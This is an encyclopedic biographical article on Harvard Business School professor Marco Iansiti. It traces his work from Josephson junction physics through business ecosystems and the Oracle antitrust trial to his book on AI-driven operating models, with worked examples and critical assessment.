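# Marco Iansiti: from physics to the strategy of AI-driven firms

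## From physics to the management of technology, 1983 to 2002

Marco Iansiti is a professor at Harvard Business School who trained as an experimental physicist and has worked since 1989 on how companies develop and use technology, most recently artificial intelligence (AI). Harvard University lists him as the David Sarnoff Professor of Business Administration. He also co-founded Keystone, a consultancy that advises on technology, economics and strategy. Keystone's staff page, *Our people define us*, lists him as a senior partner and board member. Keystone (2026), which announced an acquisition that September, also described him as co-chair of its Global Strategic Advisory practice. Older biographies call him chairman of Keystone's board, but neither of these newer descriptions does.

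A few terms come up throughout his work. A firm's business model is how it creates value for customers and captures part of that value as revenue. Its operating model is the people, processes and systems it uses to deliver that value to customers. A mail-order bookshop and an online one can share a business model, buying books wholesale and selling them at a markup, but operate in almost entirely different ways. A platform is a product or service on which other firms build, or through which users and suppliers meet, such as a computer operating system or a marketplace for second-hand goods. Platforms often benefit from a network effect, in which the product becomes more valuable to each user as more users or suppliers join.

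### Physics at Harvard

Iansiti, a native of Rome, earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Harvard in 1983 and stayed for a doctorate, which he completed in September 1988. His thesis covered low-temperature electronics and techniques for making very small devices. He then spent another year at Harvard researching microelectronics on an IBM postdoctoral fellowship.

Two of his papers from this period, both in *Physical Review Letters*, concern the Josephson junction. This is a pair of superconductors (metals that carry current without resistance when cold enough) separated by a very thin layer of insulator. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and the pairs can tunnel through the insulator, so a current can flow across it without a voltage. The size of the current depends on the phase difference between the two sides, which is roughly how far their quantum waves are out of step.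 If the current exceeds a maximum, called the critical current, a voltage appears.

But two conductors with an insulator between them are also a capacitor, and it takes energy to charge a capacitor. For a single electron of charge e and a capacitance C, the charging energy is e²/2C. In ordinary electronics, C is so large that this energy is negligible. A smaller junction has a smaller C and therefore a higher charging energy. Even then, the charging energy matters only if the device is cold, because random thermal motion supplies energy of about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. When kT is much larger than e²/2C, heat constantly gives electrons the energy they need, and thermal noise hides the effect of any single electron.

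With an electron charge e of 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb and a capacitance C of 1 femtofarad, or 10⁻¹⁵ farad, the charging energy e²/2C is 1.28 × 10⁻²³ joule. Dividing this by Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joule per kelvin, gives a temperature of about 0.9 kelvin. At room temperature, near 300 kelvin, thermal energy is more than 300 times the charging energy and hides it. At 0.023 kelvin, the lowest temperature in the Harvard experiments, the charging energy is about 40 times the thermal energy.

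For *Charging Energy and Phase Delocalization in Single Very Small Josephson Tunnel Junctions* (1987), Iansiti, Johnson and colleagues made junctions of this kind out of tin and tin oxide, with areas between 0.4 and 0.02 square micrometres. They looked for competition between the charging energy and the Josephson energy, which measures how strongly the two sides are coupled. A large Josephson energy holds the phase difference near a definite value. A large charging energy makes the charge more definite, which spreads out the phase difference, because charge and phase obey an uncertainty relation like the one between position and momentum.

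In the junctions with low electrical resistance, the critical current rose steadily as the temperature fell, as it usually does. In the high-resistance junctions, it rose just below 3.75 kelvin, where the tin became superconducting, then dropped with further cooling and rose again near the bottom of the temperature range. These junctions also showed some resistance below the critical current, where an ideal junction has none. The sample with the highest resistance is close to the worked example, with an estimated charging energy of 0.9 kelvin and a Josephson energy of 0.3 kelvin. Standard theory, which ignores fluctuations of the phase, predicted a critical current of 14 nanoamperes for this sample, but the group measured 1.15 nanoamperes. Their own estimate, which treated the phase as spread out, was 0.9 nanoamperes.

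That is a good match for what the group called a rough argument. But it depends on a capacitance they estimated from the junction's area, without including any capacitance the connecting wires may have added.

In *Crossover from Josephson tunneling to the Coulomb blockade in small tunnel junctions*, Iansiti and colleagues (1988) went further by changing the balance between the two energies within a single device. They applied a magnetic field, which weakens the Josephson energy. When the two energies were about equal, the critical current was far below its normal value and the junction had some resistance at every current. With a weaker Josephson energy, signs of the Coulomb blockade appeared alongside the Josephson tunnelling. In the Coulomb blockade, almost no current flows at low voltage, because an electron crossing the junction would gain less energy than it takes to charge the junction.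 The threshold voltage, e/2C, is about 80 microvolts for a capacitance of 1 femtofarad. In still stronger fields the superconductivity disappeared and only the plain blockade remained. Theodore Fulton and Gerald Dolan of Bell Labs had observed the blockade cleanly in 1987, in junctions connected in pairs.

### From the laboratory to the business school

Iansiti joined the faculty of Harvard Business School in 1989. He had made microelectronic devices, and he went on to study companies that made them. The biographies from Harvard and Keystone don't otherwise connect his physics to his management research. In 2004 the US government called him as an expert witness on business software in its antitrust case against Oracle. Oracle objected, among other things, that his advanced degrees were in physics. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition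 to Defendant's Motion* (2004) defended him by citing his fifteen years of research and teaching at the business school and his work for companies. It did not argue that physics had taught him a way of studying firms, but a brief written to win a motion is weak evidence about anyone's intellectual history.

His first book, *Technology Integration: Making Critical Choices in a Turbulent World* (1997), brought together eight years of research on how organisations get from research to a product on the market. Technology integration is Iansiti's term for choosing and refining technologies so that they fit together in a product. Suppose engineers choose a new ceramic for mounting computer chips because it carries heat away better than the old material. When the factory bonds it to the metal wiring that the rest of the machine requires, the two expand at different rates and the ceramic cracks.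 The problem lies in the combination of materials, and if the engineers discover it only after they have fixed the design, they have to redo months of work.

To study this, Iansiti compared development projects in which rival firms faced nearly the same technical problem. He began with mainframe computers, whose makers in the United States, Japan and Europe all had to find new ways of packaging and connecting the chips in their processors. He later studied semiconductors and software. He judged a project by how long it took, how much engineering effort it used and how well the resulting technology performed, so a project that was fast because it attempted something easy would not automatically count as a success.

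The better projects differed from the rest mostly in the work done before detailed design began. In the better ones, a core group of people who had worked on earlier projects assessed each candidate technology against the whole product and the factory that would make it. They also ran experiments early, under conditions close to real production. In the weaker projects, specialists tended to choose each component technology on its own merits and leave any mismatches to be sorted out later. By this account, a firm with excellent research can still do badly if nobody is responsible for deciding which results to combine.

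In testimony that the Department of Justice cited, Iansiti described his general method as comparing independent case studies. This method suits questions about how something works, because the researcher can follow a decision from the laboratory to the factory and see where it went wrong. It is less useful for showing how much any one practice contributes. A firm that can spare its most experienced engineers for early integration work probably has other advantages too, such as money, better equipment, and a good relationship between its research and production staff. Comparing a modest number of projects cannot fully separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the practice.

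### Software on internet time

The internet software industry of the mid-1990s was an extreme case of the same problem. A company building a web browser could find that both the technology and what customers wanted had changed before it finished. Software companies conventionally wrote down the requirements, then designed the product, built it and tested it, which works well enough if the requirements don't change. Alternatives already existed, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Product-Development Practices That Work*, few studies had confirmed their benefits, and the most widely quoted accounts drew on only a few successful projects.

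Iansiti took this up with Alan MacCormack, a colleague at Harvard Business School, and Roberto Verganti of the Politecnico di Milano. *Developing Products on Internet Time* (MacCormack, 1999) describes interviews with more than 30 project managers between 1996 and 1998. The research covered products from companies including Microsoft, Netscape, Yahoo and NetDynamics. *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001), published in *Management Science*, reports the statistical results from an analysis of 29 completed projects. AcaWiki's summary, *Developing products on "Internet time"*, describes the paper as continuing Kathleen Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi's work on how computer makers speed up development.

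The researchers measured the outcome by asking a panel of industry experts to rate each product's quality against its competitors. This was a sensible choice, because sales would also have reflected marketing budgets, and the project managers could hardly have graded their own work fairly. The researchers compared these ratings with how flexible each project was. They considered a process flexible if the team could keep generating new information, and acting on it, for a larger part of the development cycle.

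Three features of a project went with better products:

- The team had put more effort into the architecture, the overall division of the software into parts and the connections between them. With a good division, programmers can change one part late in the project without breaking the others.
- Customers had received a working version early, while much of the functionality was still missing. Their reactions then arrived when there was still time to use them.
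- The developers had more "generational" experience, which counts how many product generations a person has worked on from start to finish and is different from years on the job.

As in the earlier book, teams on the good projects learned about the whole product early, from something that resembled real use. But the mainframe teams did most of their learning before the design was firm, while the internet teams kept parts of the design open and went on learning almost until release. This flexibility is much easier in software, where a change means rewriting code, than it would be in a factory that had already bought its machines.

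The study is correlational, so it shows which practices and outcomes occurred together, not whether one caused the other. Nobody could move experienced developers from one internet company to another and observe the effect on the software, the way the physicists of 1988 could turn up a magnetic field and observe its effect on a junction. An obvious rival explanation is that strong teams may design better architectures, ship test versions sooner and also write better software, without the early test version causing the improvement. MacCormack's wording in 1999, that projects with a more flexible approach "yielded better performing products", is more causal than the study's design allows.

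All 29 projects in the sample had reached completion, so it would exclude any flexible project that collapsed under constant changes of plan, the kind of failure a sceptic would want to know about. With only 29 cases, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to differ from zero at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a practice with a real but moderate effect. The projects also all came from one young industry in which conditions changed unusually fast. The study's claim was about environments of that kind, and it gives little reason to think that a maker of accounting software with stable requirements should work the same way. Despite these limits, the study was a clear advance on lessons from a handful of famous successes, because it included projects that had done less well.

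### A doctoral programme and a software company

In July 1998 Iansiti co-designed a doctoral programme in information technology and management, which the business school ran jointly with Harvard's Division of Engineering and Applied Sciences. He co-chaired it until January 2004. Its stated purpose was to study "technological aspects of business and, conversely, business aspects of technology development". He also taught MBA students and executives, and wrote teaching cases, which describe real decisions for a class to debate. His cases on software companies covered Microsoft's Office business, Yahoo's mail system and the search company Inktomi, among others.

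Iansiti also advised NetDynamics, which made one of the first application servers (software that runs programs for many users over a network) in the Java programming language. Sun Microsystems agreed to buy the company in 1998. NetDynamics was also one of the companies in his internet research, so he both advised and studied at least one firm. That gave him access an outsider would lack, but it is also a reason for some caution about how detached his observations could be.

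Iansiti had a more direct role at Model N, a software company that later went public. Keystone names him as a co-founder, and he served as vice president of products and strategy, a job that included product management and product marketing. Companies used Model N's software alongside their existing large financial systems to manage prices and contracts. Such software has to fit both the customer's other systems and the way its staff actually set prices and approve contracts, so Iansiti's job now required the sort of choices he had spent the 1990s studying in other people's projects.

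## Business ecosystems, Keystone and the Oracle trial, 2003 to 2009

In the 1990s Iansiti studied how a firm should choose the technologies in its own products. But a company that writes accounting software for personal computers also depends on decisions it has no part in, such as what Microsoft puts into the next version of Windows. In 2004 he and Roy Levien, of the economics consultancy NERA, published a theory of this kind of dependence, using the term business ecosystem for a loose network of firms whose success depends on one another and often on a shared platform. Their Harvard Business Review article *Strategy as Ecology* (2004) attributed the success of Microsoft and Wal-Mart less to the companies themselves than to the networks around them. Their book, *The Keystone Advantage*, followed that summer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the book drew on research Iansiti had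 done between 1995 and 2003 on how companies such as CVS and Johnson & Johnson used software.

James Moore had applied ecology to business a decade earlier in *Predators and Prey* (1993), which appeared in the same issue of Harvard Business Review as an article by Iansiti on research and development. Moore described companies that evolve together, usually around one or more leaders. Iansiti and Levien added a set of roles and a way to judge how well an ecosystem is doing.

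### Keystones, dominators and niche players

The main role takes its name from biology, where a keystone species has an effect on its surroundings far out of proportion to its numbers. Sea otters in the Pacific Northwest, for example, eat sea urchins, and where the otters declined, the urchins overgrazed the kelp that many fish and other animals depended on. Iansiti and Levien (2004) described some firms in similar terms in *Keystones and Dominators*, a longer working paper. A keystone firm supports the health of its ecosystem by providing shared assets and leaves much of the value to others.

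Microsoft's operating system, Windows, was their leading example. Suppose there are 1,000 programs and 500 kinds of device, such as printers and screens. If every program needed its own instructions for every device, programmers would have to write 500,000 sets. If each program and each device only has to work with Windows, 1,500 sets are enough.

A dominator takes over its ecosystem instead, and *The Keystone Advantage* distinguishes two kinds. A physical dominator does most of the work itself. IBM did this in the early 1960s, when it made every component of its mainframes and supplied the installation, custom software and financing. A value dominator owns little of the network but takes so much of the money that the firms around it struggle to survive. Iansiti and Levien's account of Yahoo and AOL during the internet boom comes close to this. The two portals charged young internet companies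 many millions of dollars for traffic, and Iansiti and Levien argue that these charges helped to sink those companies and then hurt the portals too.

Most firms are niche players, which specialise in one thing and rely on a keystone for the rest. NVIDIA designed graphics chips but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and it also used TSMC's library of standard circuit designs. A firm can have both roles at once, and NVIDIA was also becoming a keystone for makers of PCs and game consoles, which it supplied with chips, programming tools and training. Seeing NVIDIA as an emerging keystone was good judgement in 2004, given how much of the AI industry now builds on its processors.

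Iansiti and Levien proposed distinguishing keystones from dominators by the share of an ecosystem's niches a firm occupies, since both kinds of firm can grow. A firm in 10 of an ecosystem's 100 niches might expand into 5 more. If the expansion makes so many new kinds of business possible that there are now 200 niches, the firm's share falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and it is acting as a keystone. If the firm instead pushes others out of those 5 niches, its share rises to 15 per cent, and it is acting as a dominator.

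There is no agreed way to count niches. When Microsoft built a web browser into Windows, it looked like a dominator if the browser was a niche of its own, but more like a keystone if the browser was a feature of the operating system.

### Measuring an ecosystem's health

Iansiti and Levien judged an ecosystem by whether it keeps creating opportunities for its members and for those who depend on it. They proposed three measures.

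| Measure | What it covers | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | How well members turn technology and other inputs into new or cheaper products | Total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined), its growth over time, and how cheaply new technology reaches members. The book uses return on invested capital. |
| Robustness | How well the ecosystem survives shocks, such as a new technology | The survival rate of member firms, and how much of their relationships and past investment remains in use |
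| Niche creation | How much useful variety the ecosystem adds | The number of new products and businesses in a given period, and their value |

The argument that keystones make an ecosystem more robust comes from research on networks. In many networks, a few hubs have far more connections than the other members. Such a network holds together when members drop out at random, because most of those lost have few connections, but it can break up if a hub drops out. Iansiti and Levien accepted both points, so in their account a keystone protects its ecosystem against many failures but not against the failure of the keystone itself.

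They preferred niche creation to a count of species or firms because variety isn't always useful. A common operating system, for instance, reduces the variety of operating systems but can make many more kinds of program worth writing.

### Microsoft and its partners

Iansiti and Levien counted 38,338 partner firms in 32 categories, using a summary that Microsoft supplied from its database. The largest group was 7,752 systems integrators, which make software from different suppliers work together for a customer. Another 5,747 companies offered development services, and 4,743 were campus resellers. Independent software vendors, which write their own programs to run on Windows, numbered 3,817, or about a tenth of the total.

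Some of these firms got both customers and technology from Microsoft. In 1996 Microsoft built version 3.0 of its Internet Explorer browser out of components that other companies could put into their own programs. Intuit used them to add web features to Quicken, its personal finance program, without having to write a browser. Quicken continued to do well against its direct competitor, Microsoft Money.

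The partner count shows that Microsoft had a large and varied network. But it covers only a single moment, so it can't show whether the partners were surviving, becoming more productive or moving into new niches. Many of them also resold, installed or taught Microsoft's products, so their number partly reflects how much Microsoft sold.

Iansiti and Levien also interviewed Ralf Brown, the chief technology officer of IDe, which built its software for managing product development on Microsoft's tools. When they asked what would happen if IDe had to stop using Microsoft's platform, even if it could switch to another, Brown replied, "It would be the end of the world". They took this as a measure of how much a niche player gains from a keystone, but it is equally a measure of how much the keystone could charge. IDe also wasn't an independent example, since Iansiti had served as an adviser to the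 company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Objections and later theories

Critics of the ecosystem idea have asked what the biology explains. Iansiti and Levien used biology as a source of ideas and wanted the evidence to come from business. They did not claim that industries are ecosystems. They also pointed out that organisms rarely combine into new organisms, while firms combine technologies all the time, and they used Iansiti's earlier work on technology integration to cover what the analogy left out.

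The analogy therefore explains rather little. An otter eats urchins because it is hungry and benefits the kelp by accident, but a firm decides how much value to leave to its partners. Predicting that decision requires knowing the firm's incentives.

Deog-Seong Oh and colleagues made a related complaint in 2016 about the term "innovation ecosystem", arguing that "eco" added little to the older idea of an innovation system and that people design such systems, while natural ecosystems evolve. Paavo Ritala and Argyro Almpanopoulou replied in 2017 that the term was worth keeping if scholars used it more carefully, because the members of these networks do depend on one another and change together. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it does little to support Iansiti and Levien's stronger claim that a central firm does best by being generous.

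Other scholars kept the word "ecosystem" but relied less on biology. Ron Adner's 2017 definition starts from a particular offer to customers and includes the partners who must work together to deliver it. Under this definition, an electric car maker's ecosystem would include the companies that run charging stations, because the car is of little use on a long journey without them.

In 2018, Michael Jacobides, Carmelo Cennamo and Annabelle Gawer asked why firms form ecosystems when they could buy what they need on the open market or make it themselves. They pointed to products that different firms can develop separately but have to adapt to one another. For example, a phone app's developer has to write it for a particular operating system but doesn't work for the company that owns the system.

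Both definitions give an ecosystem a clearer boundary. Iansiti and Levien had defined the boundary by how strongly firms interact, without specifying a threshold. Without a threshold, health is hard to measure, because the survival rate of Microsoft's ecosystem could change a lot depending on whether it includes the campus resellers. The three measures of health can also give conflicting results, and there is no rule for weighing one against another.

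A more practical worry is that a keystone can attract thousands of firms and then exploit them by raising its prices or copying their products. Jacobides and colleagues' account helps explain why. An app written for one system is worth little on another until it is rewritten, so its developer has little bargaining power once it is written. Iansiti and Levien recognised the danger. They suggested that niche players might connect to several keystones and warned them against positioning themselves too close to the edge of an expanding platform, as Netscape arguably had with its browser.

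They remained optimistic because a keystone that harms its partners should end up with a weaker ecosystem and lose to a healthier one. That requires a healthier ecosystem that the partners can afford to join, and Brown's answer suggests that moving can be very expensive. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through its conduct towards Netscape. So a firm can help most of its ecosystem and still break the law in dealing with a member that threatens it.

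The theory did make a testable prediction, that dominators would eventually lose to keystones and their partners. Iansiti and Levien gave Apple as an example of a failed dominator, because it had long refused to license its operating system and made so much of its product itself. Apple later had enormous success with the iPhone. It still didn't license the operating system, but it opened its App Store to outside developers in 2008. This is mixed evidence for the theory at best, and it doesn't justify Iansiti's claim, in a column for the trade publication eWeek, that the keystone strategy is "a reliable approach to achieving sustainable competitive performance".

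### Keystone

By then Iansiti was selling strategic advice as well as publishing it. According to Keystone Strategy, he co-founded the firm in 2003. "Keystone" is also the book's term for the role it recommends. The firm's biography of him doesn't name the other founders or the first clients. In his personal consulting, he had already advised Merloni, a European appliance maker, on which business software to buy. In 2004 such choices became the subject of a federal trial.

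### United States v. Oracle

In June 2003 Oracle launched a hostile bid for PeopleSoft, a rival maker of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which organisations use to run functions such as payroll and accounting. The US government and ten states sued in February 2004 to stop the takeover. They relied on section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

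The government limited its case to human resources and financial software that could meet the needs of large, complex enterprises. It called this "high function" software and argued that only Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German company SAP sold it, so the merger would reduce the number of competitors from three to two. Iansiti was called as a government expert witness to show that no other vendor could meet those needs.

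Iansiti began with a list of vendors, 145 according to the U.S. Department of Justice and 148 according to the later ruling. To stay on the list, a vendor had to sell in the United States, be financially sound, make a deliberate effort to sell to large enterprises and offer basic functions such as a general ledger. Iansiti then compared the remaining products with the requirements of large enterprises, such as the ability to combine accounts from across the organisation. He relied mainly on the documentation that vendors gave to customers.

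He testified that Lawson, a smaller vendor in Minnesota, had a human resources product that could represent only three levels of an organisation and a financial product that could represent only five, while Oracle's and PeopleSoft's products could represent any number. Microsoft had four separate product lines, sold only through resellers, and he did not expect it to replace them with a single product until 2009. Only Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP met the full requirements.

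The screening was systematic, but the third condition excluded vendors because of the customers they were pursuing at the time. Some of those vendors might have sought larger customers if a merged Oracle had raised its prices.

Oracle tried to keep Iansiti from testifying. It pointed to his physics degrees and objected that he had never studied ERP software and that his method belonged to no academic or professional discipline. The government answered that he was using the case comparisons he used in his research, and pointed to his time at Model N. eWeek's *Judge Rules Expert Witnesses Will Take the Stand* (2004) reported that Judge Vaughn Walker rejected this challenge and Oracle's objections to the government's economists, Kenneth Elzinga and Preston McAfee. Walker was hearing the case without a jury, and courts have less reason to exclude an expert when there is no jury to mislead.

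Walker's decision for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order Thereon*, described Iansiti as "well qualified to opine on features of ERP products". But Walker found that the testimony failed to establish a market. Iansiti did not claim to have done an economic study of the industry, and he conceded that no clear line separated customers with high-function needs from the rest. He also conceded that several apparently large and complex companies had managed with other vendors' products, outsourcing or their old systems.

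The missing boundary would have mattered less in Iansiti's academic work. In a paper dated two days before the government sued, he and Levien had written that an ecosystem's boundary is often hard to establish and that gauging how strongly firms interact is better. A court, however, needs to know which firms to count when it has to calculate market shares.

In antitrust law, a market consists of products that limit one another's prices. Under the US merger guidelines, the test was to suppose that a single company controlled every product in the proposed market and raised prices by a small but lasting amount, usually about 5 per cent. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market was too narrow and had to include those products.

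A price increase may lose money even if only a few customers leave. Let x be the increase and m the profit on one more sale, both as fractions of the old price. The increase loses money if sales fall by more than x/(x + m). An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, though selling and supporting it costs more, so suppose m is 0.9. For a 5 per cent increase, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, so the increase would lose money if 6 of 100 equally large customers left.

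A comparison of features can show that Lawson's product does less than Oracle's, but not how many customers would accept it as it is, or pay someone to adapt it, to avoid paying Oracle 5 per cent more.

A difference in features does not provide a natural market boundary, because most products have some feature that their rivals lack. Iansiti himself testified that no vendor could meet all the high-function needs of every customer. Defining markets strictly by features might put Oracle and PeopleSoft in separate markets too, leaving no competition between them for the merger to harm. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice maintained in its *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2004) that the markets were "defined entirely by what the software can do".

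Customers' choices also counted against the government. Fleet Boston, a bank with more than 50,000 employees, decided that $12 million was too much for a PeopleSoft upgrade and outsourced its human resources work to Fidelity instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Justice itself chose financial software from AMS over products from Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP shortly after it brought the case.

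The government had a serious argument. North Dakota's chief information officer testified that competition between Oracle and PeopleSoft had probably lowered each company's final bid by $6 million to $8 million. Vendors negotiated discounts with individual customers, so a merged company might have raised prices only for customers with no alternative, and other customers' ability to switch would not have protected them. A salesperson can identify such captive customers one at a time, but the government had to describe them well enough for a court to identify them, and neither Iansiti nor its other witnesses did so to Walker's satisfaction.

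Walker ruled for Oracle in September 2004. After considering all the evidence, he found that the government had not proved its product market, or that the market was confined to the United States. It would be unfair to blame Iansiti alone for the loss, because the government had called him to explain what the software could do and had left the economics to Elzinga and McAfee. Oracle completed the purchase in January 2005 for about $10.3 billion.

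### One Strategy and Windows 7

Iansiti returned to product development inside a single company with *One Strategy: Organization, Planning, and Decision Making* (2009), written with Steven Sinofsky, who led the engineering of Windows 7 at Microsoft. The book combines posts from Sinofsky's internal blog with Iansiti's commentary. The previous version, Windows Vista, had come out late and disappointed many users. For Windows 7, senior managers set the overall aims and the teams who would do the work proposed features. They agreed on a plan before writing most of the code. Sinofsky and Iansiti used the term "strategic integrity" for a close match between what a company intends to do and what its people do.

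The internet companies of the 1990s had done well by keeping their designs open until late. Windows was harder to change because so many other companies' programs and devices had to keep working with it. Sinofsky's posts give a view of these decisions that an outside researcher would struggle to get. But the book follows one successful project, was co-written by the manager who ran it, and lacks the comparison with weaker projects that made Iansiti's earlier studies informative.

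## Platforms, data and the AI-driven firm, 2010 to 2022

By 2010 Iansiti had a theory of how a central firm keeps its partners, but it did not explain how a newcomer could take them away. A new games console, for example, attracts few buyers until it has games and few developers until it has buyers, so the older console has an advantage even if the new one is better. Zhu and Iansiti (2012), in *Entry into platform-based markets*, built a mathematical model to find out when the better platform wins anyway. Feng Zhu, who studies competition between platforms, later became Iansiti's colleague at Harvard Business School.

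### When a better newcomer wins

In the model, consumers consider each platform's quality, its current applications and the applications they expect it to get. The entrant's success depends on the strength of the indirect network effect and on the consumers' discount factor. The indirect network effect is the process by which users attract applications and applications attract users. The discount factor is how much weight consumers give to future applications compared with present ones.

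A simplified version, without expectations, shows why the strength of the network effect matters. Suppose developers write games for each console in proportion to its number of users. Let r be the ratio of the entrant's users to the incumbent's, q the same ratio for quality, and e the strength of the network effect. New buyers then split between the entrant and the incumbent in the ratio q × rᵉ to 1.

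An entrant whose product is 10 per cent better has a q of 1.1. If it starts with a quarter of the incumbent's users and e is 0.5, it wins 1.1 × 0.25^0.5, or 0.55, new buyers for each one the incumbent wins. That is more than 0.25, so the entrant gains ground until it has 1.21 times the incumbent's users. If e is 1.5, it wins only 0.14 new buyers for each one the incumbent wins, and falls further behind. To overtake the incumbent, it would have needed to start with about 83 per cent of the incumbent's users. A moderate network effect therefore magnifies a small advantage in quality, while a strong one protects whichever firm is ahead. Expectations can also protect the incumbent, because buyers who care a lot about future games will avoid a console they expect to fail.

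Zhu and Iansiti applied the model to Microsoft's Xbox, which went on sale in 2001, about a year after Sony's PlayStation 2. They estimated that the Xbox was slightly better, and that the network effect and the discount factor were both low enough for a better entrant to overcome Sony's lead. But Microsoft sold only about 24 million Xboxes, against more than 150 million PlayStation 2s. The model describes where a market is heading, and Microsoft replaced the Xbox after four years, before the market reached its predicted end, so these sales neither refute nor confirm the model.

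Zhu and Iansiti, working with Xinxin Li and Ehsan Valavi, later found that the shape of a network matters as well as its size. Iansiti and Lakhani (2020), in *Competing in the Age of AI*, explained the result by comparing Uber with Airbnb. A passenger in Boston gains nothing from Uber's drivers in San Francisco, so a rival needs only enough drivers in Boston to compete there. Travellers use Airbnb to find rooms in other cities, so a rival has to attract hosts in many places. Uber's drivers and passengers can also keep several ride apps on their phones, which limits what each app can charge. That made profits hard to earn, but Uber reported its first annual operating profit in 2023.

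### From machines to hub firms

Karim Lakhani, Iansiti's co-author on that book, is a Harvard Business School professor who studies innovation and crowdsourcing. The two had already written *Digital Ubiquity* (2014), a Harvard Business Review article about how software was spreading into older industries. A digital signal can be copied without loss and sent to one more user at almost no cost. Once a machine has sensors and a connection, its maker can therefore sell more than the machine itself. Their main example was General Electric (GE), which had begun to connect equipment such as wind turbines to software and to charge some customers for better results.

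GE proved a poor example of the idea. The technology worked in individual cases, but GE did not become a successful software company. It had aimed for $15 billion a year in digital revenue by 2020, but in 2018 it announced plans to move its industrial software into a separate company, which would start with about $1.2 billion in annual revenue.

In *Managing Our Hub Economy*, Iansiti and Lakhani (2017) examined the companies that had gained most from the change. They defined a hub firm as a company through which a large share of an economy's digital connections and data passes, and named Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. A hub can use its users and data from one market to enter another, as Alibaba did when it expanded from online shopping into payments and then loans.

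Iansiti and Lakhani argued that hub firms were capturing a "disproportionate and expanding share" of the value they helped to create, and that their leaders therefore had a duty to share more of it and to sustain the businesses and communities that depended on them. This extended the keystone role from one ecosystem to the whole economy. But Iansiti and Lakhani did not say how to measure a proportionate share, so it is hard to tell when a hub firm has done its duty.

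### The AI factory

*Competing in the Age of AI* is mainly about operating models. A traditional bank that wants to make twice as many loans needs more loan officers, managers and offices, and it becomes harder to run as it grows. Iansiti and Lakhani argued that this complexity limits a firm's scale (how much it can deliver), scope (how many different things it can offer) and learning (how quickly it improves). Software eases all three limits if it replaces employees on the critical path, the steps that must finish before the customer gets the service. Employees still design and supervise the system, but customers don't have to wait for them.

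Their name for the system that makes this possible is the AI factory. It has four parts. Suppose a streaming company such as Netflix wants to keep subscribers who are about to cancel:

- The data pipeline gathers viewing records, corrects errors and puts everything into a consistent form.
- The algorithms learn from past customers which patterns tend to come before a cancellation, and estimate the risk for each current subscriber.
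- The experimentation platform tries a remedy, such as different recommendations, on a random group and compares the group with everyone else. This shows whether the remedy causes people to stay.
- The software infrastructure connects the other parts to the app, so that a successful remedy reaches millions of subscribers automatically.

Better recommendations lead to more viewing, which produces more data for improving the recommendations. Netflix's history shows how much the data pipeline matters. When it posted DVDs, it knew which films people ordered, how long they kept them and how they rated them. After it began streaming in 2007, it could also see when they paused, skipped or stopped watching.

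Software widens a firm's scope by using the same data for several purposes. Iansiti and Lakhani also stressed that none of this requires human-like AI, since most of the algorithms are standard ones adapted to a narrow task. Building the data pipeline is often harder. A hotel chain may hold a guest's address, travel habits and meal choices in separate systems that identify the guest differently, and it can't learn much from them until someone links the records.

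### Ant's loans and Ant's capital

The book's main example was Ant Financial, now Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company. Its payment service, Alipay, began in 2004 as a way for the shopping company Alibaba to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrived. In 2006 Alipay had 33 million users and 460,000 transactions a day. By 2009 it had 150 million users and 4 million transactions a day, so the average user used it about twice as often.

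Ant used these records, among others, to decide whom to lend to. At MYbank, its online bank for small businesses, an application took three minutes and approval took one second, with no employee involved. The company said it could process a loan for RMB 2, compared with RMB 2,000 at a traditional bank. On the average loan of about RMB 17,000, the traditional bank's processing cost would be almost 12 per cent of the amount lent, before funding costs and defaults, compared with about 0.01 per cent at MYbank. A bank with the higher cost would have to turn away most small shopkeepers, but MYbank could lend to them at a profit.

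MYbank is the book's best evidence that software changes which customers a firm can serve. By January 2017 it had served more than 5 million small businesses and entrepreneurs, and in 2018 it had only about 300 employees. That headcount doesn't include all the work behind each loan, because MYbank relied on Ant's technology and Alibaba's sales records. In its figure for total lending, the book wrongly equates RMB 800 billion with $18 billion, when it was worth about $116 billion at the time.

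In a Harvard Business Review article with the same title as the book, Iansiti and Lakhani wrote that Ant had more than ten times as many customers as the largest US banks and less than a tenth as many employees. The comparison makes Ant look more efficient than it is, because someone who buys coffee with Alipay counts as one customer, as does someone with a mortgage, who needs far more attention from a bank.

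Iansiti and Lakhani singled out a data breach as the danger at Ant, but the company's biggest setback came from regulators. Ant planned to raise more than $34 billion in November 2020 by listing its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing two days before trading was due to start, and shortly after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation.

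Regulators worried about who would bear the losses on Ant's loans. Ant's prospectus showed about RMB 1.7 trillion of consumer credit arranged through its platform, but other institutions had funded or bought about 98 per cent of its lending. Draft rules published the day before the suspension required online lenders to supply at least 30 per cent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If this rule had applied to the whole RMB 1.7 trillion, Ant's share would have risen from about RMB 34 billion to RMB 510 billion. Software had removed the loan officer as a bottleneck, but lenders still had to pay for capital.

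In 2021 regulators ordered Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company, and in July 2023 they fined it about RMB 7.1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, compared with more than $300 billion in the planned listing. It remained large and profitable, but the book's account of limitless growth had omitted a constraint that matters for any lender.

In their book, Iansiti and Lakhani also admired Peloton because its online classes could take any number of riders. But the company had to make and sell exercise bikes too, and when demand fell after the pandemic it was left with too much capacity. In February 2022 it cut about 2,800 jobs and replaced its chief executive.

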